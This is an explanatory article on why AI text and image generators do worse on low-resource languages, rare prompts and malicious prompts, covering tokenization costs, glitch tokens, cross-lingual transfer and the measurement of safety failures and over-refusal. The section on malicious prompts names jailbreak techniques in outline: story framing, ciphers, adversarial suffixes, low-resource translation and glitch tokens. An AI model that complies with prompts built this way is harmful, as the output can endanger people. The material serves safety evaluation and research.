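# Why large text and image generators still fail on other languages, unusual inputs and malicious prompts

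## How text and image generators handle a prompt

A text generator is a program that writes a reply to a written request, called a prompt. An image generator produces a picture from a prompt. The text generators behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, a kind of neural network. These networks are very large arrangements of simple arithmetic units, and engineers set their internal numbers by running enormous amounts of text through them. Many recent image generators also contain a language model.

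Text and image generators do best on ordinary requests in English and a few other languages that have a lot of text online. They do worse in languages with little text online and on unusual requests in any language. Some people also write prompts to get harmful output that the developers have tried to prevent.

### From prompt to text

Suppose someone types "Give me a recipe for lentil soup for four." *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes what follows as a loop. The software first puts a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and any earlier turns of the conversation before the request. Then the tokenizer, a fixed program, splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Common English words mostly stay whole, while words in many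 other languages are split into more pieces. Some tokens are so rare in training text that the model learns them badly.

Each token number becomes a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a new list for each token. These lists, called activations, hold the information the network has extracted from the text up to that layer. Information moves between tokens mostly through attention, which scores how relevant other tokens are to a given token and blends in information from the relevant ones. Türkoğlu (2026) uses the word "bank" as an example in *Large Language Models*. If "river" appears nearby, attention brings in that context, and the activations for "bank" come to represent the edge of a river rather than a financial institution.

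The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The software may pick a token other than the most probable one, so the same prompt can produce a different reply on each run. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.

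Predicting text does not in itself make a program helpful, let alone careful. Developers get there by training in stages:

1. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across huge collections of text, mostly from the web, and the training program adjusts the network after each error.
2. In instruction tuning, the model trains on a much smaller set of instructions with good responses.
3. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better.
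4. In the last stage it earns rewards for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Jurafsky and Martin give a typical training example, in which the response to a request for someone's social security number is an apology and an explanation that obtaining it without consent is illegal. After enough examples like that, the model is likely to continue such a prompt with the opening words of a refusal. It produces the refusal by predicting text, as it does any other response, and has no separate mechanism for blocking requests, though researchers can find a signal in its activations that accompanies refusals.

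Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model. A safety filter, or guard model, is a separate program that checks prompts or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such filters, one that checks the prompt and one that checks the answer as it is generated. A later design, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer in agreed code words can look harmless on its own. It runs a more computationally demanding check only on material that a lighter one has flagged, and it adds small detectors that work directly on the model's activations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layering safeguards in this way, partly so that each can catch what another misses.

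### From prompt to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which steer those steps. Jurafsky and Martin define an encoder as taking in tokens and producing one list of numbers for each token.

Early image generators commonly encoded the prompt with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, or T5, a model trained on text, according to *GRAN-TED* (2025). Newer ones use the activations of a full language model. The generator in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) takes them from the last layer. The generator in *SeFi-Image* (2026) takes them from several layers, then joins the text and image tokens into a single sequence and uses the same layers to process both. In either case, the denoising network receives only what the encoder passes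 on, so if the encoder represents a Yoruba sentence poorly, the picture starts from a poor description.

It is less settled how much of the interpreting the encoder does. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) argues that the image network does most of it, working from individual words and their order. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) instead gives the language model more to do. The language model first reasons about the request and rewrites it as a fuller description, which the image network then works from.

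The other main design is the multimodal generator, a single model built on a language model that both takes in text and produces images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives Janus and Bagel as examples. The distinction between the two designs is blurring, since some diffusion models use a language model as their encoder.

Image products also need filters at more points than text products do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against company policy before the request reaches the generator. A monitor then inspects everything that goes into the generator, including any picture the user has uploaded, and inspects the finished image before the user sees it. A prompt can still fail at that last check even if its wording is unobjectionable.

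### Three kinds of difficult prompt

The lentil soup request is about as easy as a prompt can be, because the web is full of soup recipes in English. Three changes make a prompt harder.

A question can be harder for a text generator when it is written in a poorly covered language or dialect. In Zurich German, "How do I cook lentil soup for four people?" might be "Wie choch ich e Linsesuppe für vier Lüüt?" The recipe is no harder, and any cook in Zurich could answer, but people mostly speak the dialect and write standard German, so there is far less text to learn from. Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, Jurafsky and Martin count 140 in the training data for Google's Gemini, and 119 languages and dialects in that for Alibaba's Qwen3. These counts don't show how much text there was in each language. Researchers call languages with a lot of available training text high-resource and those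 with little low-resource, but they draw the line in different places.

A rare prompt is in English but has unusual content. For example, a user might ask for a lentil soup recipe to cook at 4,500 metres, without onion, garlic or salt, with every quantity in Ottoman dirhems. The training data has some text on each of these requirements, but probably none that combines them all. For an image generator, the equivalent might be a request for a bowl of soup standing upside down on a ceiling without spilling. Such requests belong to the long tail, the many inputs that each occur rarely in training data. Questions about obscure facts also belong to it, even when they are plainly worded.

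A malicious prompt is written to get harmful output, such as working instructions for an attack or a sexual image of a real person. The writer may ask for this directly. If the model refuses, the writer may try a jailbreak, a prompt written or altered to get the harmful output anyway. The writer might put the request inside a story, encode it in a cipher, or follow it with a string of odd characters that a program has found by trial and error. Translating the request into a low-resource language can also be a jailbreak, so one prompt can be difficult in more than one way.

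### Bad answers and harmful answers

When a model writes a lentil soup recipe in broken Zurich German and leaves out the lentils, that is a failure of ability. Giving clear, accurate instructions for hurting people is a failure of safety, and it requires ability. The two are easy to confuse when testing a model, because a model that cannot do a task cannot do the harmful version of it either.

A model can appear safe in a language it handles badly because it answers harmful requests with gibberish, but this safety lasts only until the model improves. Gibberish is harmless, so a score that counts only harmful replies records it as a success. The judging instructions in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) classify incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, along with refusals. Leng and colleagues warn of the same effect in pictures, where a filter will pass an image of meaningless pixels.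 In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) dropped a whole group of test items that asked for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, because the model under test could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

Over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a harmless request, is hard to classify as either a task failure or a safety failure. A user who asks for a soup recipe and is refused doesn't get the task done, but the cause is the safety training or the filter. Tests that use only harmful prompts can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

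### Average and worst case

An average score is useful to someone with an everyday request, such as what to cook for dinner, because it measures how often ordinary requests get a good answer, but it can hide serious failures. A mean over forty languages can be high even if one of them fails almost completely. Rare prompts barely affect an average over typical traffic if the test set contains few of them, although together they make up a large share of what people might ask.

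A generator's average performance matters very little to an attacker, who can discard ninety-nine refusals and keep the one answer that works. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1 percent, fifty tries give a chance of about 39 percent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of 392 tries, where the chance reaches 98 percent. These figures assume that the attacker only repeats one prompt. A real attacker can also change the wording, so testers have to search for the worst-case performance and may not find it.

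### How researchers count

Attack success rate, the usual measure for malicious prompts, has a misleading name. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it normally counts attack goals, not attacks. If a tester tries 100 harmful requests five times each, and 20 of the 500 replies are harmful, spread over 15 of the requests, then 4 percent of attempts succeeded but 15 percent of requests succeeded at least once. A paper can report either number as the attack success rate.

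In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measure the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe, compliant answer, with one reply per prompt. They define over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. For images, Leng and colleagues generate ten pictures per prompt and record the proportion that a classifier flags. They switch off all external filters, so their score measures the model alone. OpenAI tests the whole product and sorts the results into safe pictures, blocked pictures and unsafe pictures that a user would have seen. It uses deliberately hard prompts and notes that the resulting rates do not represent everyday traffic.

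Comparing a model's behaviour across languages requires parallel prompts, which make the same requests in each language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used a language model to translate 199 harmful English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, then had native speakers check that a sample was fluent and kept its harmful intent. Without such a check, a model may seem to behave well only because the translation was garbled. Even a faithful translation carries over English examples and loses local slang and euphemism. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore remove the harmful terms from each prompt, translate the rest, and fill the gaps with generic harmful terms, groups or events from the local culture, or harmless terms. The harmless versions, which have nearly the same wording as the harmful ones, are used to test for over-refusal.

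Somebody then has to label thousands of replies in dozens of languages, and usually that somebody is a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. A survey of the practice, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), sets out the obvious difficulty: the judge may itself be weak in the language it is scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of what follows. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate will be

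TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge labels 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are 60 percent for the first system and 46 percent for the second, because the judge makes more false alarms than misses on the first and more misses than false alarms on the second. The same can happen when comparing two languages, so a measured gap between English and Bengali can come entirely from the judge's errors.

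The main remedy is for researchers to have people label a sample of replies and compare those labels with the judge's, ideally for each language separately. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports such an audit of 185 replies, with separate figures for refusal and unsafe compliance. This separation is sensible because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

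### What scale means

A "bigger model" can mean one with more parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, or one trained on more data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A larger network needs more computation for each token, so with a fixed amount of computation for training, adding parameters leaves room for less data. In an image generator, the parameters are divided between the encoder and the image network, and a developer can enlarge one without the other.

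The third quantity is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A model can write out intermediate steps before its final answer, and each extra token requires another pass through the network, with the parameters unchanged. For the soup at 4,500 metres, a model might use those steps to convert grams to dirhems and lengthen the boiling time, without having seen the two combined in training. The extra steps are less obviously useful for Zurich German, because there is little text to learn from. More training data would help there only if it included Zurich German or something close to it, which can't be determined from the total number of training tokens.

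## How text is cut into tokens, and what goes wrong there

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which in recent models has about 30,000 to 260,000 tokens. Most developers build that vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. This works well for text that resembles the sample. The extra pieces in other languages and the badly learned tokens both result from this procedure and the sample it uses.

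### Byte-pair encoding on four words

BPE usually starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a Chinese character takes three. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary can start with all of them and represent any text, if necessary one byte at a time.

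Suppose the sample consists of "soup" ten times, "soap" five times, "cup" three times, and "суп", the Russian word for soup, once. The program counts every neighbouring pair inside the words. The pair s and o comes up 15 times, more than any other, so the program adds "so" to the vocabulary and puts it in place of every s followed by o. Then it counts again. Now u and p lead with 13, from "soup" and "cup", and "up" becomes a token. The table shows the first six merges and the number of tokens in each word after every merge. (At the fourth merge two pairs tie at five, and the program takes the first.)

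| Merge | New token | Times the pair occurs | soup | soap | cup | суп |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | so | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | up | 13 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | soup | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | soa | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | soap | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | cup | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

All three English words are now single tokens. The Russian word still takes six, because each of its pairs occurs only once and more frequent pairs were merged first. Five more merges would make it a single token, but merging would stop here if the developer had set the vocabulary at 262 entries.

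To cut a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so "soups" becomes "soup" and "s". The same text always gives the same tokens.

Real samples are far larger, but places are filled in the same way, sometimes with odd results. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for the Japanese name of the god Zeus but needs three for the everyday character meaning "to say". The cuts also don't follow grammar. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that, for each of nine tokenizers, at most 35 percent of the cuts made inside Hindi and Marathi words fell at a boundary between meaningful parts.

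### What the same sentence costs in different languages

OpenAI replaced its tokenizer in May 2024, and *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) compares the old and new token counts for the same greeting in 20 languages. The two-sentence English version went from 27 tokens to 24, the Gujarati version from 145 to 33, and the Telugu version from 159 to 45. The Gujarati count fell from more than five times the English count to about 1.4 times.

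A short greeting understates the gap between languages, though. Researchers mostly measure it with FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 sentences that translators have put into some 200 languages. They divide the number of tokens a language needs by the number English needs for the same sentences, and call the result the premium. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Petrov and colleagues measured premiums of 1.48 for Portuguese, 2.64 for Bulgarian and 15.05 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. With each of the 17 tokenizers they tested, some languages needed at least four times as many tokens as others.

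A tokenizer built for German needed 1.38 times as many tokens for Zurich German as for standard German, and 1.59 times as many for the dialect of Bern. For English, measured on a different set of sentences, the ratio was 1.35, slightly lower than for any of the Swiss dialects tested.

Arimbur and colleagues repeated the FLORES-200 measurement for the languages of India in late 2026. GPT-5 still uses GPT-4o's tokenizer, and DeepSeek's V4 models cut ordinary text exactly as DeepSeek-V3 does, so those columns describe current products too. Sarvam is an Indian developer. The figures are premiums over English:

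| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral-Nemo | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 12.93 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 12.45 | 1.81 |

Tokenization of Hindi and Bengali improved a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but tokenization of Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, got slightly worse. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, fell from 0.329 to 0.232 across 204 languages. Most of the remaining inequality affects languages that few customers use.

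The Sarvam column suggests that Odia and Santali text doesn't inherently need many tokens, and that developers can design tokenizers to use fewer. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer that uses fewer tokens than GPT-4o's on 172 of 204 languages, with a vocabulary about 30 percent larger. With a vocabulary a third the size of GPT-4o's, it still used fewer tokens on 50.

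Some differences between languages would remain even with equal amounts of text. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on just one of 97 languages, and the languages still needed different numbers of tokens. Vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text before the merges both affected the number of tokens. Giving every language a bigger vocabulary did not close the gaps, but choosing a suitable size for each language reduced them significantly.

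A language's script strongly affects how many tokens its text needs, but other factors matter too. Among languages with few speakers, *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that those written in Latin script generally need far fewer tokens than the others. Yet Mizo, which uses the Latin script, needs nearly twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer in the paper's table. Yoruba, also written in Latin script, shows a similar gap when measured in tokens per word. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 2.5 to 2.9 tokens per Yoruba word for Gemma 4, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, against about 1.2 per English word.

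### Price, room and speed

Developers who build on a commercial model usually pay per token, so at the same price per token, the premium raises their bill proportionally. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. These figures assume that the premium applies equally to questions and answers. A fixed English system prompt would narrow the gap. The choice of model affects the cost even more than the language does. On Sarvam's 105B model, the Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees, far less than the English bot on GPT-4o.

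The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, is also measured in tokens. With a premium of 5, a document that fills a fifth of the window in English fills all of it in Odia. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the window holds about 7 percent as much text in Santali as in English.

Extra tokens slow a model less when it reads text than when it writes it. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that only reads text, and found that Shan sentences took almost twice as long as English ones, although they had nearly nineteen times as many tokens. Writing slows down more because each new token requires another run of the network, so a reply in Odia needs about five times as many runs as the same reply in English.

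Some speakers have been able to use fewer tokens by typing their language in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues found that this cut the token count by roughly half to three quarters for 12 South Asian languages on GPT-4's tokenizer. It makes little difference for most of these languages on GPT-4o's tokenizer, and it usually increases the count on Sarvam's newer ones.

### Tokens that the model never learned

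In the toy vocabulary, the fourth merge created the token "soa", and the fifth merged every "soa" in the sample into "soap". BPE still keeps "soa" in the vocabulary. A model trained on similar text would see it as a separate token too rarely to learn what it stands for. If a user then typed "soa", the network would receive a list of numbers that training had hardly changed.

Researchers call such entries glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to them in 2023 with a post named after one, "SolidGoldMagikarp". Many were usernames or terms from games. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The model correctly described a game studio when asked about "The Nitrome", but talked about curry dishes when asked about "TheNitrome", which is a single token.

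Besides leftover fragments, a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's can also produce tokens that the model cannot reproduce. Developers generally train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller collection of text than the model will see, and many reuse somebody else's. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) compared models that share a tokenizer, testing about a thousand suspicious tokens for each model. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same data for tokenizer and model, could not reproduce 10 of them. OLMo, which reused that tokenizer but trained on other data, failed on 178. Similarly, the largest GPT-2 failed on 67 tokens, while GPT-J, an unrelated model that reused GPT-2's tokenizer, failed on 200.

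A single file can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo used the published training data for the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to trace several tokens to one file, a list of word-game answers sorted by dialect. One of these tokens is "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for the German of eastern Switzerland.

### Finding them

Asking the model to repeat every token in a vocabulary of 200,000 takes a lot of computation, so Land and Bartolo first narrow the search by looking at the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the text. Many training programs also shrink all embeddings slightly at every step, a technique called weight decay. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore drifts towards zero or stays at its small starting values, so an unusually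 small embedding suggests that the model hasn't learned the token.

Some models use one table of embeddings both to read tokens and to predict them. There the size is a poor guide, because every prediction changes the whole table. Training pushes down the score of every token that was not the right answer, and tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo take the average embedding *u* of some tokens they know to be unused, and compute for every other embedding *e*

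1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|).

This is close to zero when *e* points the same way as *u*. They then take the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary and prompt the model to repeat each token, counting a failure if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent every time. They checked this shortcut on OLMo, whose training data is public, by testing the entire vocabulary. They found 191 failures, and 175 of them were in the top 2 percent.

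Li and colleagues' GlitchHunter relies on the observation that glitch tokens have similar embeddings. It links each token to its neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters, and keeps testing and subdividing the clusters that seem to contain glitch tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the search instead. It prompts the model to repeat a token, measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible answers, and then moves to nearby tokens that are estimated to make the model more uncertain. Given 2,000 guesses on each of ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's simpler method and 93 for GlitchHunter. Land and Bartolo's method did slightly better than GlitchMiner on one of the Qwen models.

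The number of glitch tokens in a model depends heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo's strict test typically confirms 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Li and colleagues counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length, and found 7,895 among 182,517 tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three tasks and classifies 11.9 to 19.5 percent of the vocabulary as glitches in ten open models. That figure includes a good deal of ordinary miscounting, since 15 to 29 percent of those tokens fail only the length task.

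### Current models and a repair

Glitch tokens have not gone away, since the ten models include recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. The evidence is thinner for closed models, but Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Changing the tokenizer removes the old glitch tokens but can introduce new ones. Land and Bartolo found tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

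The October 2026 repair, GlitchPatch, changes only how the text is cut. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a user asks about "fortawesome", a single token, and the model describes a game about building forts. With a space in the middle of the word, the model correctly describes an icon library. The team also tried deleting the merges that create the bad tokens. In two models, this repaired around 40 percent of the glitch tokens but increased the total number of glitches, because other words need the same merges. Deleting "rastructure", for instance, broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from it.

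GlitchPatch leaves the merges alone. It lets the tokenizer finish, looks for known glitch tokens in the result, and replaces each one with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spell the same text. The work lies in choosing the sequence, which happens in advance:

1. The program lists the ways to build the text from tokens that the model handles properly.
2. It ranks them with a quick estimate of how often their parts cause errors, and keeps the best eight.
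3. It tries these in full prompts. A candidate gains for each test it repairs, loses twice as heavily for breaking a test that the model used to pass, and pays a small charge for extra tokens.
4. The winner goes into the replacement table only if it also passes a separate set of prompts.

Across the ten models, this repaired 85.1 percent of glitch tokens and cut the average glitch rate from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. It broke no normal tokens, since it does not alter them, and it added less than 0.1 percent to the average response time. On practical tasks built around glitch tokens, such as copying text or completing names in code, accuracy in five models rose from 45.2 to 67.8 percent. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the repair cut the share of unsafe answers from 23.4 to 6.1 percent.

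This approach doesn't work for about 5 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8, which are too short to be built any other way. The provider also has to make a new table whenever the model's parameters change, which takes up to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

### Reading text that is cut the wrong way

GlitchPatch depends on models' surprising ability to process, in many cases, a word cut differently from the one standard way used in training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in three models on 20 English benchmarks, using text cut at random into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance with random cuts and 90.8 percent with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 and 79.4 percent, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 and 62.0 percent.

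For some tasks, the standard way of splitting text into tokens works worse than an alternative. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Splitting text into single characters also helped the model count letters and describe what a piece of code does.

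The ability comes from instruction tuning. Models that have only been pretrained seem to understand oddly cut text but treat it as full of spelling mistakes and continue in the same style. One began its answer to a cooking question with "I aam glade tio hear". After instruction tuning, a model answers the user's text instead of continuing it, so it writes normally.

Zheng and colleagues' results are all for English, so they don't show that languages split into many small pieces lose only money and time. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. Random cuts reduced performance by an average of 23.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Cutting text into single characters reduced Llama's performance by 41 percent. Languages that the tokenizer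 already split heavily were more sensitive. The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters, so there was hardly any other way to cut them.

This doesn't show that fine cutting causes low accuracy in those languages, since the models have also seen less text in them. But it does mean we can't assume the reassuring English result applies to them. Extra training seems to help. Ghosh and Jyothi found that a short round using only English text, cut in varied ways, made the models more robust in other languages too.

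### Models that read bytes

A model could also skip merges and read bytes directly. That would remove leftover fragments and stray usernames from the vocabulary, and with them most glitch tokens. It would also shrink the premiums, but mainly by making English longer. In the toy example, "суп" takes six tokens and "soup" takes one, while in bytes they take six and four. Petrov and colleagues give the real example of a Shan word for "you", which GPT-4's tokenizer cuts into nine tokens, while the English word takes one. ByT5, which reads bytes, needs twelve tokens for the Shan word and three for the English. The ratio falls from nine to four, even though the Shan word takes more tokens than before.

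Splitting text into bytes still leaves some languages needing more tokens than others, because UTF-8 uses three bytes per character for some scripts. With ByT5, which splits text this way, Shan needs 3.94 times as many tokens as English. The CANINE model uses whole characters instead, which lowers Shan's ratio to 1.42, but Chinese then needs only about a third as many tokens as English.

Longer sequences also make models slower. Designers can recover some of the lost speed, for example by varying how much computation the middle layers spend on each byte, but Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that such designs were not widely used. Petrov and colleagues argue for keeping tokens and building the vocabulary from a balanced set of languages. A developer would then have to train a new model from scratch, because an existing model was trained on its old tokens.

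## How much of a model's ability carries over from English

The best models now do almost as well in other languages as in English on Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam covering a wide range of academic subjects. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's result as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8 percent in Spanish, 99.2 percent in Swahili and 98.5 percent in Yoruba. The other current Claude models lose more. In Yoruba, Opus 5.5 reaches 96.3 percent, Sonnet 5.5 93.6 percent and Haiku 5.5 87.0 percent.

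The Yoruba figures were much lower in the table Anthropic was publishing in October 2025, ranging from 78.9 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 46.1 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. That table used a different translation of MMLU, so the difference between the two tables isn't an exact measure of progress. Reporting results as a percentage of the English score also overstates a weak model's ability, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing gets about a quarter of them right. A model that scored 90 percent in English and guessed every answer in Yoruba would still get about 28 percent of its English score.

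### Separating transfer from general improvement

Cross-lingual transfer is how much of a model's ability in one language carries over to another. A rising score on a Yoruba test may mean that transfer has improved, or only that the model has become better at the test in every language. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models and found that scores in other languages rise almost linearly with the score in the original language. They therefore propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, which adjusts for this general improvement.

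To compute it, they ask a model every question ten times in a source language, where the model is likely to have learned the material, and ten times in each target language. *S* is the share of correct answers in the source language, and *T* is the share in the target languages. For each value *s*, they estimate the average *T* of the questions with *S* = *s*, written E[*T* | *S* = *s*]. The score is

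HAT = 2 ∫₀¹ E[*T* | *S* = *s*] d*s*.

The integral weights every level of difficulty equally, so a stronger model doesn't score higher just because it finds more of the questions easy. If transfer is perfect, *T* equals *S* on average, so the integral is one half and the factor of 2 brings the score to 1. In practice, Bajpai and colleagues fit a straight line through the origin, *T* = *mS*, which reduces the formula to the slope *m*.

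Suppose two models answer the same three questions:

| | Model A, *S* | Model A, *T* | Model B, *S* | Model B, *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Question 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The best-fitting slope is the sum of the products *S* × *T* divided by the sum of the squares of *S*. It is 1.12 / 1.40 = 0.80 for model A and 1.80 / 2.25 = 0.80 for model B, so both models have the same HAT score. Model B's much better average in the target language could be mistaken for better transfer, and its wider gap between the two languages, 17 points against 13, for worse transfer. Both differences arise because model B is better at the questions.

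This happens with real models too. OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. On a test of factual recall, the larger one answers 25.4 percent of the target-language questions correctly and the smaller one 18.0 percent, yet both have a HAT score of about 0.82. A wider gap can also mislead. From the 1-billion-parameter to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the gap on a reasoning test grew from 2.7 to 6.4 points, while the HAT score rose from 0.58 to 0.77. A larger model sometimes transfers better, but a higher raw score doesn't show that it does.

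### Reasoning carries over better than facts

Bajpai and colleagues found clear progress on two tests that mostly require reasoning. MGSMv2 consists of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. Its median HAT score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones. MMLU-ProX-Lite is a harder multiple-choice exam in English and 28 other languages, including Yoruba, Wolof and Zulu. Its median score rose from 0.75 to 0.93. Bajpai and colleagues describe transfer as nearly solved on both tests.

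The "newer" group leaves out some recent models. The procedure picks the set of recent models that best fits its own line and groups the rest with the older ones. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, it moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 into the older group. Splitting the models strictly by date also shows progress, so the selection didn't create it, but 0.93 is the median for a favourable subset.

Bajpai and colleagues found no improvement over time on factual questions like the one in reasoning. They used a test called ECLeKTic, and *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) explains that its questions come from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. One German question, for example, asks which country AFN Bremerhaven was in. A model that learned the answer from German text then gets the question in eleven other languages, with web search turned off.

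Recall suffers most when the two languages use different scripts. On ECLeKTic, the average HAT score was 0.79 where source and target shared a script and 0.62 where they didn't. On the two reasoning tests, script made almost no difference. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, reached a similar result with five open models. They controlled for how well each model reads each language, using a comprehension test that requires no outside knowledge. A shared script then raised accuracy by 12 points on ECLeKTic and 13 on a similar test. After they also controlled for script, it made no significant difference whether the languages belonged to the same family or whether the question was in its original language.

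Names are part of the problem. A Serbian monastery has one spelling in Cyrillic and perhaps several in Latin letters, and the model has to recognize that they all refer to the same place. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the original name at the start of the model's reasoning, accuracy across scripts rose by an average of 2.1 points in three models, compared with 0.5 points within a script. That closes a small part of the gap, and some of the rest may come from the questions, since a rare name may have no agreed spelling in the other script.

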